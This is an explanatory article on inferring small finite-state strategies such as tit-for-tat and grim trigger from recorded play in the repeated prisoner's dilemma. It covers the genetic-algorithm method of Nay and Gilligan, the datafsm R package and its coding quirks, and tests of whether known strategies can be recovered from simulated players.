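# Inferring Small Finite-State Strategies from Play in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

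## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies as small machines

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Whatever the other does, a player earns more by defecting, but both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. If the same two people play many rounds, each can respond to what the other did before, and a player may then earn more by cooperating. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the repeated game to study how cooperation arises without a contract to enforce it.

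Researchers who run the game in a laboratory can record a player's moves but cannot see the rule the player followed. Such a rule can be written as a finite-state machine, which has a few internal states, a move for each state, and instructions for switching between states. Inferring a strategy then means finding the machine that best accounts for the recorded moves. Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, did this by computer search on more than 135,000 choices that people made in laboratory games, without naming any candidate strategies beforehand.

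### The game and its payoffs

Nay and Gilligan use the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to the row player.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so two players who each follow this reasoning earn 1 apiece, though both would earn 3 by cooperating. Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T, here 4), reward (R, 3), punishment (P, 1) and sucker's payoff (S, 0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

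Repetition alone does not remove the problem. If both players know that round ten is the last, they will defect in it because no later round depends on what they do. Their choices in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid this by having a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. The game continues with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability, which the players know. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, credit Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan with introducing this method in 1978. One complete repeated game between the same two players is called a supergame. It lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 1/2 and four at δ = 3/4.

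To see how an uncertain end can sustain cooperation, suppose the other player follows grim trigger: cooperate until the opponent defects, then defect for good. A player who always cooperates against this strategy expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every round after it, for an expected total of

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which can vary widely with the payoffs. In the experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) report in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. The threshold was 0.72 when R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, was 32 points, 0.40 when it was 40 and 0.08 when it was 48.

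Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who both always defect are also each doing the best they can against the other. The threshold also leaves out the sucker's payoff S, which matters to a player who is unsure which kind of opponent they face. If the opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger becomes the better choice in the game above only when δ is at least 1/2.

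People behave only roughly in line with this. The 2016 survey pools 157,170 choices from 15 papers. In the first round of their seventh supergame, 49 per cent of participants cooperated where the threshold permitted it and 14 per cent where it did not. The 49 per cent figure averages treatments where nearly everyone cooperated with others where hardly anyone did. The payoffs and δ therefore don't determine what a given person is doing, and finding that out requires looking at strategies.

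### Why a full strategy cannot be written down

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every history, meaning every possible sequence of past rounds, including sequences that never occur. Each round has four possible outcomes, cc, cd, dc and dd, where the first letter is the player's own move. The number of histories therefore quadruples with every round, from 1 before the first round to 4, 16 and 64 before the next three. A plan for three rounds has to choose between two moves at each of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, so there are 2²¹ possible plans, a little over two million. For four rounds there are about 4 × 10²⁵.

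In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Abraham Neyman describes the number of strategies as growing double exponentially with the number of rounds. For a hundred rounds, he points out, writing that number in decimal form would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

Strategies are also hard to observe. A ten-round supergame has 349,525 histories at which a plan must specify a move, but the players reach only ten of them. Dal Bó and Fréchette note in their survey that cooperation makes the problem worse. If everybody in a session follows grim trigger, nobody ever defects, so the experimenter never finds out how anyone would have responded to a defection.

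### Moore machines

The way out is to consider only strategies that need little bookkeeping. Robert Aumann suggested in 1981 that economists use automata for this purpose, and Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a theory on the idea. His players must each use a Moore machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state. It has four parts:

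1. a finite set of states, Q;
2. a first state, q⁰;
3. an output function f, which gives a move, cooperate or defect, for each state;
4. a transition function τ, which gives the next state from the current state and what the players have just done.

In round one the player makes the move f(q⁰). The function τ then determines the next state from the current state and the round's outcome, and f determines the next move from that new state. This repeats until the supergame ends.

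Rubinstein meant the machine as a model of limited reasoning, or "bounded rationality". He argued that rules of behaviour take effort to operate and that people try to limit that effort. He measured it by counting states, a measure he called naive. His players care first about their average payoff, and among strategies with the same payoff they prefer the one with fewer states. If two players both use grim trigger, neither ever enters the defecting state, so even this slight preference leads each to drop it. Neither can then punish a defection, so cooperation in every round cannot be a solution of his game. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) also measures complexity by counting states.

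Describing a player as a machine doesn't require believing that people carry such diagrams in their heads. Rubinstein conceded that the description is somewhat artificial, and Dal Bó and Fréchette claim only that people's actions can be thought of as the outcome of strategies.

The table below shows four standard strategies as machines. Each row is a state, with the first state on top. The state's name is also its move (C for cooperate, D for defect). The last four columns give the next state after each outcome. Italics mark outcomes that can follow a state only if the player makes the other move by mistake.

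| Strategy | State and move | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | *D* | *D* | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | *C* | *D* |
| | D | *C* | *D* | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | *C* | *D* |
| | D | *D* | *D* | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | *D* | *C* |
| | D | *C* | *D* | D | C |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous by winning both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (4 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, found in evolutionary simulations that win-stay, lose-shift could correct occasional mistakes, which tit-for-tat cannot.

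Apart from the italicized cells, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the two most familiar strategies in the literature, differ only in what they do after dc, when the player has defected and the other has cooperated. A tit-for-tat player then cooperates, while a grim-trigger player keeps defecting.

Here is tit-for-tat against an opponent who plays C, D, D, C, C, D.

| Round | State | Player's move | Other's move | Outcome | Player's payoff | Next state |
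|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | cc | 3 | C |
| 2 | C | C | D | cd | 0 | D |
| 3 | D | D | D | dd | 1 | D |
| 4 | D | D | C | dc | 4 | C |
| 5 | C | C | C | cc | 3 | C |
| 6 | C | C | D | cd | 0 | D |

The player earns 11 points and the opponent 15. The four-point gap comes from round 6, where the opponent defects and the supergame ends before the player can reply. Against the same six moves, a grim-trigger player would have played C, C, D, D, D, D, and a win-stay, lose-shift player C, C, D, C, C, C. All three strategies make the same moves in the first three rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift first differs from the other two in round 4, and grim trigger first differs from tit-for-tat in round 5.

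### Mistakes and memory

People press the wrong button, lose track or act on a whim. Researchers usually model these lapses as implementation errors, in which a player has a small probability of making the opposite of the move that the strategy prescribes. Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, distinguish these from perception errors, since after an implementation error both players still see correctly which moves they made. Nay and Gilligan let the error probability range from 0, where the player follows the strategy exactly, to 0.5, where both moves are equally likely. Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, build the error into the machine. Their "85% tit-for-tat" moves between states exactly as tit-for-tat does, but makes the prescribed move only 85 per cent of the time.

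Small errors can have large effects. When two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, the first then copies that, and they take turns defecting until another error occurs. In the long run their average payoff falls to (T + R + P + S)/4, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. With the payoffs used here, that is 2 points a round, compared with 3 for error-free cooperation. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover quickly. After the mistake they both defect once, get a low payoff, and go back to cooperating. Two grim-trigger players end up in mutual defection and stay there, apart from further errors.

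Errors are also why the table has italic cells. Rubinstein's transition function depends only on the other player's move, which is enough when players make no errors, because the state already fixes the player's own move. With errors, any of the four outcomes can follow the same state, so the table needs all four columns. Authors sometimes fill the extra cells differently. In the survey's drawing of grim trigger, a player's own accidental defection sets off the trigger, while in the version Engle-Warnick and colleagues use, only the opponent's defection does.

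A machine's next state can depend on both its current state and the last round's outcome, whereas a memory-one strategy chooses its next move from the outcome alone. A deterministic memory-one strategy (one with no chance in it) is therefore a list of four moves, one for each of the columns cc, cd, dc and dd, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such lists. In the state table, it is a two-state machine whose two rows are the same. Tit-for-tat has C, D, C, D in both rows, and win-stay, lose-shift has C, D, D, C.

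Grim trigger's rows differ. If the opponent defects in round 2 and then cooperates for fifty rounds, the grim-trigger player still defects in round 52 because of that one defection. When players make no mistakes, a memory-one rule can imitate this, because a player who defected in the last round must already be in the defecting state. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists GRIM among the sixteen rules, as C, D, D, D. The list and the machine differ when a player in the defecting state cooperates by accident while the opponent also cooperates. The last outcome is then cc, so the four-entry list prescribes cooperation, while the two-state machine prescribes defection.

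A two-state machine can therefore retain information that no fixed number of recent rounds contains. Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, define memory depth as the smallest number of recent rounds needed to determine the next move. The paper's machines attach the move to the transition instead of the state. Memory depth was infinite for all but four of the finite-state strategies in a public software library, and several of the strategies with infinite depth have only two states. A machine with more states can still have finite memory depth. For example, the library's guide, *Strategy Archetypes*, describes a three-state machine that defects for good after two defections in a row, and its memory depth is two.

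The alternative, lengthening the list, soon becomes unwieldy. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that looking back two rounds instead of one raises the number of deterministic rules from 2⁴ to 2¹⁶.

### The inference problem

The inference problem is the reverse of the worked example. A researcher has both players' moves from one or more supergames and wants to find the machine's number of states, its starting state, the move it makes in each state, and the state it goes to after each outcome.

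Observed play cannot fully identify the machine that produced it. Engle-Warnick and colleagues point out that renaming the states or adding a state that no transition leads to does not change play, so they keep one machine from each set of equivalent machines. A more serious ambiguity arises when both players cooperate throughout a supergame, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift and unconditional cooperation would all produce that play.

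Errors make the machine still harder to identify, since a surprising move may be a slip or a sign of a different machine. Take the tit-for-tat player's moves from the six-round example, C, C, D, D, C, C, and suppose that the error probability is 0.05. Tit-for-tat prescribes all six moves, so it produces them with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Grim trigger produces them only with slips in rounds 5 and 6. The probability is then 0.05² × 0.95⁴, or about 0.002, which is 361 times smaller than under tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift and unconditional cooperation also need two slips each, so these six rounds strongly favour tit-for-tat but cannot rank the other three.

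Fit alone cannot show which machine a player is using either. A six-state machine can reproduce this record, or any other six-round record, without error if each state makes one of the recorded moves and then passes to the next, whatever the opponent does. But that machine would be useless for predicting the seventh round. Nay and Gilligan therefore tune the number of states, judging each size of machine by how well it predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

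## Searching for the machine that best predicts recorded choices

Because a machine with enough states can reproduce any record, Nay and Gilligan fix the number of states first and then look for the machine of that size that predicts the most choices. They search with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random machines, scores each one by how many recorded choices it predicts, and builds the next population mainly from the machines that scored well. After many generations, it returns the best machine it has found.

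### Writing a machine as a string of bits

A genetic algorithm cuts up and recombines candidates, so Nay and Gilligan write each machine as a string of zeros and ones. The string lists the moves (the action vector) and then the transitions (the state matrix). A two-state machine needs two bits for its moves and eight for its transitions, since each state has an entry for each of the four outcomes. The starting state needs no bits because every machine starts in state 1.

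The best two-state machine that Nay and Gilligan found for human players has this string:

0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

Reading it takes three steps.

1. Undo the Gray code, an alternative way of writing binary numbers. The first bit of each part stays as it is. After that, a 0 means "same as the previous decoded bit" and a 1 means "the opposite". The action vector stays 0, 1, and the state matrix becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.
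2. Add one to every entry. The moves are now 1, 2, where 1 stands for cooperate and 2 for defect. The transitions are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, where the numbers name states.
3. Fill the table column by column, with the outcomes in the order cc, dc, cd, dd.

| State and move | after cc | after dc | after cd | after dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cooperate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, defect | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

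This machine cooperates in the first round and afterwards only when both players have just cooperated. Nay and Gilligan call it noisy grim.

Programmers usually choose a Gray code because neighbouring numbers then differ in only one bit. The package that implements the method in R, a programming language for statistics, loses this advantage. Its encoding file, *build bitstring* (2021), and its decoding file, *decode state mat* (2021), both apply the Gray code to the whole state matrix in one pass instead of to each entry separately. In a two-state machine, changing one raw bit therefore reverses that entry and every entry after it, and reversing a single entry requires changing two bits unless it is the last one. If the first of the eight transition bits above changes from 0 to 1, all eight transitions reverse, and the resulting machine defects after cc and cooperates after everything else.

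### Scoring a machine by its next-move predictions

A machine's score, or fitness, is the share of recorded choices that it predicts correctly. In each round of each supergame, the program compares the move of the machine's current state with the move the person made. It then looks up the next state using the actual outcome, even if the prediction was wrong.

The tit-for-tat player from the six-round example chose C, C, D, D, C, C against an opponent who chose C, D, D, C, C, D. Noisy grim correctly predicts five of the player's six choices.

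| Round | Last outcome | State | Prediction | Player's move | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | C | C | yes |
| 2 | cc | 1 | C | C | yes |
| 3 | cd | 2 | D | D | yes |
| 4 | dd | 2 | D | D | yes |
| 5 | dc | 2 | D | C | no |
| 6 | cc | 1 | C | C | yes |

The machine mispredicts round 5, but the player's actual move produces the outcome cc, which returns the machine to state 1 for round 6. If the program had used the machine's own prediction instead, the outcome would have been dc, and the machine would have stayed in state 2 and mispredicted round 6 as well. The score therefore measures how well a machine predicts a player's next move given the actual history of play. A machine could score well and still produce supergames quite different from the recorded ones if it played them by itself.

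### From one generation to the next

Nay and Gilligan ran the algorithm on 108,305 choices, 80 per cent of their data, and kept the rest for a final test. The run took a few seconds on what they call a modest laptop.

1. **Start.** The program creates 175 random machines. An analyst who already has a theory about the players can put chosen machines into this first population, but Nay and Gilligan did not.
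2. **Score.** It decodes each string and calculates the machine's accuracy on the training data.
3. **Select.** It draws machines from the population with replacement, favouring accurate ones, so a good machine may enter the breeding pool several times and a poor one not at all.
4. **Cross over.** With probability 0.8, a pair of selected strings is cut at the same random point and the two strings exchange their tails.
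5. **Mutate.** With probability 0.1, a string has one random bit changed.
6. **Keep the best.** The top 5 per cent, about nine machines, pass unchanged into the next generation, so the search never loses the best machine it has found.
7. **Stop.** The program repeats steps 2 to 6 until it reaches a set number of generations, or until the best score has not improved for a set number of them.

The paper describes step 3 in two ways. In its pseudocode, a machine's chance of selection is proportional to its accuracy, while the run on human data used linear ranking, in which that chance depends only on the machine's rank. Ranking suits this problem better because proportional selection would only weakly favour more accurate machines. A machine with 80 per cent accuracy would be only 14 per cent more likely to be drawn than one with 70 per cent.

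Crossover should combine the strengths of two parents, but the Gray code can prevent this. In the package's coding, tit-for-tat is 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Tit-for-tat and noisy grim both defect after cd and dd and differ only after dc. If the program cuts both strings after the fifth of their ten bits and swaps the tails, one child always cooperates and the other defects only after dc. Neither child defects after cd or dd, although both parents do. With uncoded bits, the same cut would have preserved everything the parents had in common.

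The package's default settings differ somewhat from the paper's. According to *Measure Model Performance*, the source file that contains the main fitting function, the default population is 75 machines. The program stops after 25 generations without improvement, or as soon as a machine predicts every choice. The maximum number of generations is 50 plus the square of the string's length, or 150 for two states and 779 for three.

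### How many machines there are

Ten bits make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings, but many of them describe the same behaviour. Eight transition bits give 256 possible state matrices. In 16 of these, state 1 leads back to itself after every outcome, so the machine never reaches state 2. Each of the other 240 gives a strategy that needs two states only if the states make different moves. This can happen in two ways (cooperate first or defect first), so there are 480 two-state strategies. The other 544 strings all amount to always cooperating or always defecting, which brings the number of different behaviours to 482.

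The same thing happens with larger machines. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues analysed random 16-state machines and found that choosing a machine's parts uniformly at random gives a strong bias towards simple strategies.

A genetic algorithm is hardly necessary for two-state machines, which have only 482 distinct behaviours. Scoring each behaviour once takes fewer evaluations than running three generations of 175 machines, and it is certain to find the best one. The algorithm becomes useful when the number of states goes up.

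| States | Bits in the string | Possible strings | Strings that describe a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 27 | 134 million | 4.3 million |
| 4 | 36 | 69 billion | 69 billion |
| 5 | 65 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The last two columns differ because one bit can name two states and two bits can name four, but no number of bits names exactly three. A three-state machine needs two bits for each of its 12 transitions, and one of the four combinations refers to a fourth state that does not exist. Only (3/4)¹² of the strings, about 3 per cent, never refer to that state. When crossover or mutation produces an invalid string, the package discards it and tries again.

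Even valid three-state strings contain many duplicates. Of the 531,441 possible state matrices, 486,000 make all three states reachable. Swapping the names of states 2 and 3 doesn't change how a machine plays, so half of these are duplicates. With eight ways to assign moves to states, just under two million machines remain. A computer could still check all of them, though it would take far longer than a few seconds on the full data. Checking every machine with four or more states is infeasible.

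### Choosing the number of states

Adding a state can never lower the best possible accuracy on the data used for fitting, because a larger machine can always copy a smaller one. In their second application, Nay and Gilligan fitted machines to records from 1948 to 1999 of whether countries that share rivers cooperated over water. Accuracy rose from 73 per cent with two states to 78 per cent with three and 82 per cent with four. The data set was too small to set any of it aside for testing, so they could not test whether the extra states captured something real about the countries or only chance features of the sample.

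Nay and Gilligan use cross-validation to choose the number of states when there are enough data. The program divides the training data into k groups, ten for example. It sets one group aside, evolves a machine of a given size on the rest, and measures the machine's accuracy on the group it set aside. It does this for each group in turn and averages the results. It repeats the procedure for every size under consideration and keeps the size with the best average. Accuracy on unseen choices usually rises at first as states are added, because a larger machine can represent more of the patterns in people's choices, and then falls as the machine starts to fit noise. The separate 20 per cent test set is not used to choose the size, so it still gives a fair estimate of the final machine's accuracy.

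The manual, Nay and Gilligan's *Estimating Finite State Machine Models from Data* (2021), adds that ties go to the smaller number of states. By default, cross-validation is off and machines for a game with two moves have two states. Nay and Gilligan present the noisy grim machine as the fittest two-state machine, and they give no cross-validated scores for larger machines on the same human data.

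The package's code for this step, *evolve model cv*, keeps all the rounds of a supergame in the same group. Neighbouring rounds resemble each other, so a machine trained on some rounds of a supergame and tested on the others would look better than it is. The code also appears to contain a mistake. According to a comment, each group in turn serves as the test set, but the next line trains on that group and tests on all the others. This makes no difference with the default of two groups, but with ten, each machine learns from a tenth of the data instead of nine tenths. Larger machines need more data, so the mistake probably favours smaller ones.

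Nay (2015), in *Example with real data*, applied five-fold cross-validation to an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, in which a computer sometimes reversed the move a player had chosen. Nay fitted a separate machine, with up to six states, to each of the experiment's six versions of the game. The procedure chose two states for the version without reversals, four for three of the versions with reversals, and two for the remaining two, where the payoffs were least favourable to cooperation. So the best number of states depends on the game even when the experimenters and procedures are the same, and a two-state machine fitted to data pooled from many games may be too small for some of them.

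### Predictors and their importance

The columns of the state matrix can be based on any yes-or-no facts about the past, not only the last moves of two players. The analyst can also turn a quantity into a yes-or-no predictor by splitting it into high and low values. The river study's predictors were whether the countries had a conflict over water in the previous year, whether they cooperated in that year, and whether they had signed a water treaty in any earlier year.

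Each extra predictor doubles the number of columns. Two predictors give four columns, one for each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, while three give eight and four give sixteen. A two-state machine with four predictors has 34 bits, nearly as many as a four-state machine for the ordinary game. Nay and Gilligan are more concerned that such a machine is hard to interpret, because its diagram has sixteen labelled transitions out of every state. They recommend using fewer than four predictors, and the package warns users who supply more than three.

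An analyst with a longer list of predictors can shorten it before fitting, either with a standard variable-selection method or by keeping the top-ranked predictors from another statistical model. A slower way is to fit one machine with all the predictors, keep the three most important to its predictions, and fit again. The slowest but most reliable way is to fit a separate machine for every combination of up to three predictors and keep the best one.

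To rank predictors, the program changes one entry of the finished state matrix at a time, replacing a transition to state 1 with a transition to state 2 or the reverse. It records how much each change reduces accuracy, adds up the losses in each column, and rescales the totals so that the most important column gets 100. If changing an entry doesn't affect accuracy, the data cannot determine that entry.

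In Nay's six fitted two-state machines, cc was more important than dd by 78 points out of 100 when the computer never reversed a move, by 65 when it reversed one move in sixteen, and by 12 when it reversed one in eight. In the two versions with the payoffs least favourable to cooperation, dd was more important, by 31 and 15 points. Nay reads these differences as effects of the game's design on behaviour. But an entry can only affect accuracy in rounds where the machine uses it, so a column's importance also depends on how often its outcome occurs. Where mutual cooperation is rare, cc will score low even if everyone responds to it in the same way.

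The importance scores are less trustworthy for machines with more than two states. The code in *var imp* is meant to replace each entry with a different state chosen at random, but an indexing error often leaves the current state among the options. Some entries therefore stay the same, and the importance of the affected columns comes out too low.

### Fitness as prediction instead of payoff

Researchers had evolved strategies for the prisoner's dilemma long before Nay and Gilligan. Axelrod bred them with a genetic algorithm, and the economist John Miller and the computer scientist David Fogel bred finite-state machines. They measured a strategy's fitness by the payoff it earned in simulated games. Ashlock and colleagues, working in the same tradition, used a method similar to Nay and Gilligan's. They encoded a 16-state machine as 161 bits, kept the highest-earning players of each generation,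 and replaced the others with offspring made by crossover and mutation.

When fitness measures how well a machine predicts recorded choices instead of how much it earns, a machine with a lower payoff can win. Assuming the opponent would not have reacted, always defect would have earned 15 points against the six opponent moves in the example above, and tit-for-tat earned 11, so always defect is fitter by payoff. But always defect correctly predicts two of the tit-for-tat player's six moves, and tit-for-tat predicts all six.

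Recorded choices also stay the same throughout the search, so a machine's accuracy does too, and it makes sense to speak of the best machine for a data set. When fitness is payoff, a machine's score depends on which other machines are in the population, and a strategy that does well in one generation may do badly in the next once the strategies it exploited have disappeared. However, evolution for payoff offers a reason why a strategy might survive, whereas evolution for accuracy describes how people play without suggesting why.

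John Duffy and Jim Engle-Warnick had already applied genetic search to experimental data in 2002, using genetic programming, which evolves whole computer programs, to model players' behaviour. Nay and Gilligan chose to evolve only Moore machines. A free-form program can take almost any shape, which makes overfitting easier and the search longer. The analyst must also make sure that every crossover yields a program that runs.

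### The software

The package is called datafsm. Its scoring function is written in C++ because scoring the machines takes up nearly all the computing time. The package's input is a table with one row per choice, giving the round number, the choice, and one to three predictors. It comes with 168,386 rounds of recorded play from 30 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The code is open source under the MIT licence, and Gilligan now maintains it.

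R Observatory's statistics page for *datafsm* shows that the package works but is little used. It was first released in September 2015. CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, removed it in January 2017 because its maintainers had not fixed problems despite reminders, and it returned that June. The latest version, 0.2.4, dates from May 2021. In June 2026 it passed 11 of CRAN's 13 checks cleanly and received minor notes on the other two. It is downloaded about seven times a day, and no other package depends on it. Its automated tests cover 39 per cent of the code, which may be why the mistakes in the cross-validation and importance code remain.

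### What the fitted machine leaves out

Accuracy counts only whether a prediction was right. If people cooperate after cd 5 per cent of the time in one data set and 45 per cent of the time in another, the best prediction is "defect" in both, and the fitted machines will be identical. To see exactly what this assumes, suppose that a player follows a machine with the same error probability, ε, in every round. If the machine gets h choices right and m wrong, the probability of the record is

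(1 − ε)ʰ εᵐ.

If players slip with the same probability ε in every state and after every outcome, and ε is below one half, the most accurate machine is also the one with the highest likelihood. Noisy grim's accuracy of 82 per cent on unseen choices would then imply a slip in almost one round out of five, which is a lot to attribute to pressing the wrong button.

Accuracy is also misleading when one move is rare, as Nay and Gilligan point out. If players defect in 90 per cent of rounds, a machine that always defects is 90 per cent accurate but captures nothing about how players respond to each other. The package offers alternatives such as sensitivity, the share of actual cooperative moves that the machine predicts. Sensitivity is misleading when used alone, because a machine that always cooperates gets a perfect score.

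Fitting one machine to everybody can also mislead when players use different strategies. If 60 per cent of players always cooperate, the rest always defect, and every supergame lasts ten rounds, the most accurate machine cooperates first and then repeats the player's own last move. It predicts the cooperators perfectly and misses only the defectors' first moves, for an accuracy of 96 per cent. Nobody in this population follows that rule, but it predicts well because a player's last move shows whether they always cooperate or always defect. Noisy grim also uses the player's own last move, so some of its accuracy could come from the same source. Fitting a separate machine to each game, as Nay did, still pools different people. Fitting one to each person would avoid this, but one person's supergames may never reach many of the transitions.

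Small machines also lose some predictive power. Nay (2014), in *Predicting Cooperation and Designing Institutions*, used a combination of neural networks to predict 90 per cent of unseen choices in an overlapping collection of more than 140,000. Those networks had over 60 pieces of information about each choice, including the payoffs, longer stretches of history, and the moves that tit-for-tat and other known strategies would have made. Noisy grim uses only the last round, and its accuracy is within eight percentage points of theirs. The two test sets differed, so the gap is a rough measure of the accuracy lost by using a model that fits into a two-row table.

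Finally, the search may miss the best machine. The manual warns that the algorithm is "not guaranteed to return the best result", and the package can run it several times and keep the best outcome. This hardly matters for two states, since the analyst can check all 482 behaviours, but there is no such check for larger machines. *A more bio-plausible approach to the evolutionary inference of finite state machines* describes finding a machine that generalises well to unseen examples as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. According to the same paper, evolutionary algorithms cope with noisy data better than the older methods do, but their performance drops as the target machine grows. If a search for a five- or six-state machine finds nothing better than a smaller one, the analyst cannot tell whether the extra states are useless or the algorithm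 failed to find a use for them.

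## When a known strategy can be recovered from its play

To test a fitting method, a researcher can simulate players who follow a known strategy, fit a machine to their moves and compare it with that strategy. The test can fail even when the search is perfect, because the recorded play may not distinguish the known strategy from others.

### What one defection reveals

If two tit-for-tat players meet and neither makes a mistake, every outcome is cc. Always-cooperate, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift would have produced the same outcomes. A longer supergame doesn't help, because all four strategies keep cooperating after cc.

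Now let the opponent defect by mistake in round 3 and otherwise keep to tit-for-tat.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Outcome | Strategies that fit the player's moves so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | cc | all four |
| 2 | C | C | cc | all four |
| 3 | C | D | cd | all four |
| 4 | D | C | dc | tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift |
| 5 | C | D | cd | tit-for-tat |
| 6 | D | C | dc | tit-for-tat |

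The player's move in round 4 shows the response to cd and rules out always cooperate. The move in round 5 shows the response to dc and rules out grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, both of which would have defected again. After that the players take turns defecting and dd never occurs, so the record still fits a strategy that defects only after cd. The researcher can see the response to dd only if the opponent makes another mistake in a round when the player defects.

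How much a mistake reveals also depends on the opponent's strategy. If a grim-trigger opponent had made the same mistake in round 3, the player's defection in round 4 would have made the opponent defect from round 5 onwards. By round 7 the record would have included the player's response to all four outcomes.

### When two machines are the same strategy

Some ambiguities remain however long the record is, because the two machines are one strategy written in two ways. *The parametrized probabilistic finite-state transducer probe game player fingerprint model* (2014), which maps the space of two-state deterministic machines, describes a strategy by the quantity

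ρ(w, z) = Pr(player makes the moves w | opponent makes the moves z).

Two machines are the same strategy if they have the same ρ for every w and z. For machines without chance, this means they make the same moves against every possible opponent. A program can check this by running both machines side by side on the same inputs. If they never reach a pair of states whose moves differ, they are the same strategy. Two two-state machines have only four pairs of states, so the check is short.

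A two-state machine has ten elements, made up of two moves and eight transitions. In each state, two of the four outcomes can occur only after a mistake, so a player who makes no mistakes never uses four of the transitions, and no amount of play can determine them. That leaves two moves and four transitions identifiable, and reduces the 482 behaviours of two-state machines to 26.

Grim trigger and noisy grim are among the pairs that produce identical play when players make no mistakes. They differ only in what a player in the defecting state does after cc, and a player who makes no mistakes never gets cc in that state. People don't follow any fixed machine exactly, so Nay and Gilligan could determine all eight transitions from the human data.

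The mathematician Daniel Ashlock compared strategies by their payoffs. His fingerprint of a strategy is its average payoff per round against a family of probe opponents. A typical probe cooperates at random with probability x, defects at random with probability y, and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used here, the fingerprints of three familiar strategies are:

- always cooperate: 3(1 − y)
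- always defect: 1 + 3x
- tit-for-tat: 1 + 2x/(x + y)

The last formula follows because, in the long run, a tit-for-tat player and the probe each cooperate with probability x/(x + y). Strategies with different formulas must be different, but grim trigger and always defect have the same long-run average, 1 + 3x, whenever y is above zero. In that case the probe defects sooner or later, a grim-trigger player then defects for good, and the rounds before that don't affect the long-run average.

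Memory depth, the number of recent rounds that determine the next move, gives another partial test of whether two machines play the same strategy. Gaffney and colleagues point out that, unlike the number of states, it doesn't depend on how the strategy is written down. Tit-for-tat needs two states as a Moore machine and only one if moves are attached to transitions, but its memory depth is one in both forms. Two machines with different memory depths must therefore play different strategies. Different strategies can also share a memory depth, as tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do.

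### Simulated players with known strategies

Nay and Gilligan simulated players who followed tit-for-tat or grim trigger but made the opposite move with probability p. They used all four pairings of the two strategies and 21 values of p, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025. In one condition both players made mistakes, and in the other only the opponent of the player under study did. For each of the 168 combinations, they generated 25 sets of 4,000 rounds, about 17 million rounds in all, fitted a machine to each set, and counted how many of the six identifiable elements were wrong.

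When the players made no mistakes, most of the fitted machines had at least two wrong elements. Both strategies open with cooperation, so every round in every pairing was cc. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 384 predict such a record perfectly, and a random starting population of 175 machines would contain about 66 of them. A machine drawn at random from those 384 has two or more wrong elements 79 per cent of the time. Because all 384 fit the record equally well, the genetic algorithm had no basis for choosing among them, and its result was close to a random draw.

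When both players made mistakes with a probability between 0.025 and 0.325, every fitted machine was correct. Above 0.325, the number of wrong elements rose quickly. At 0.5, the player's moves are random, so there is no strategy to find. When only the opponent made mistakes, the method found the player's strategy at every noise level above 0.025.

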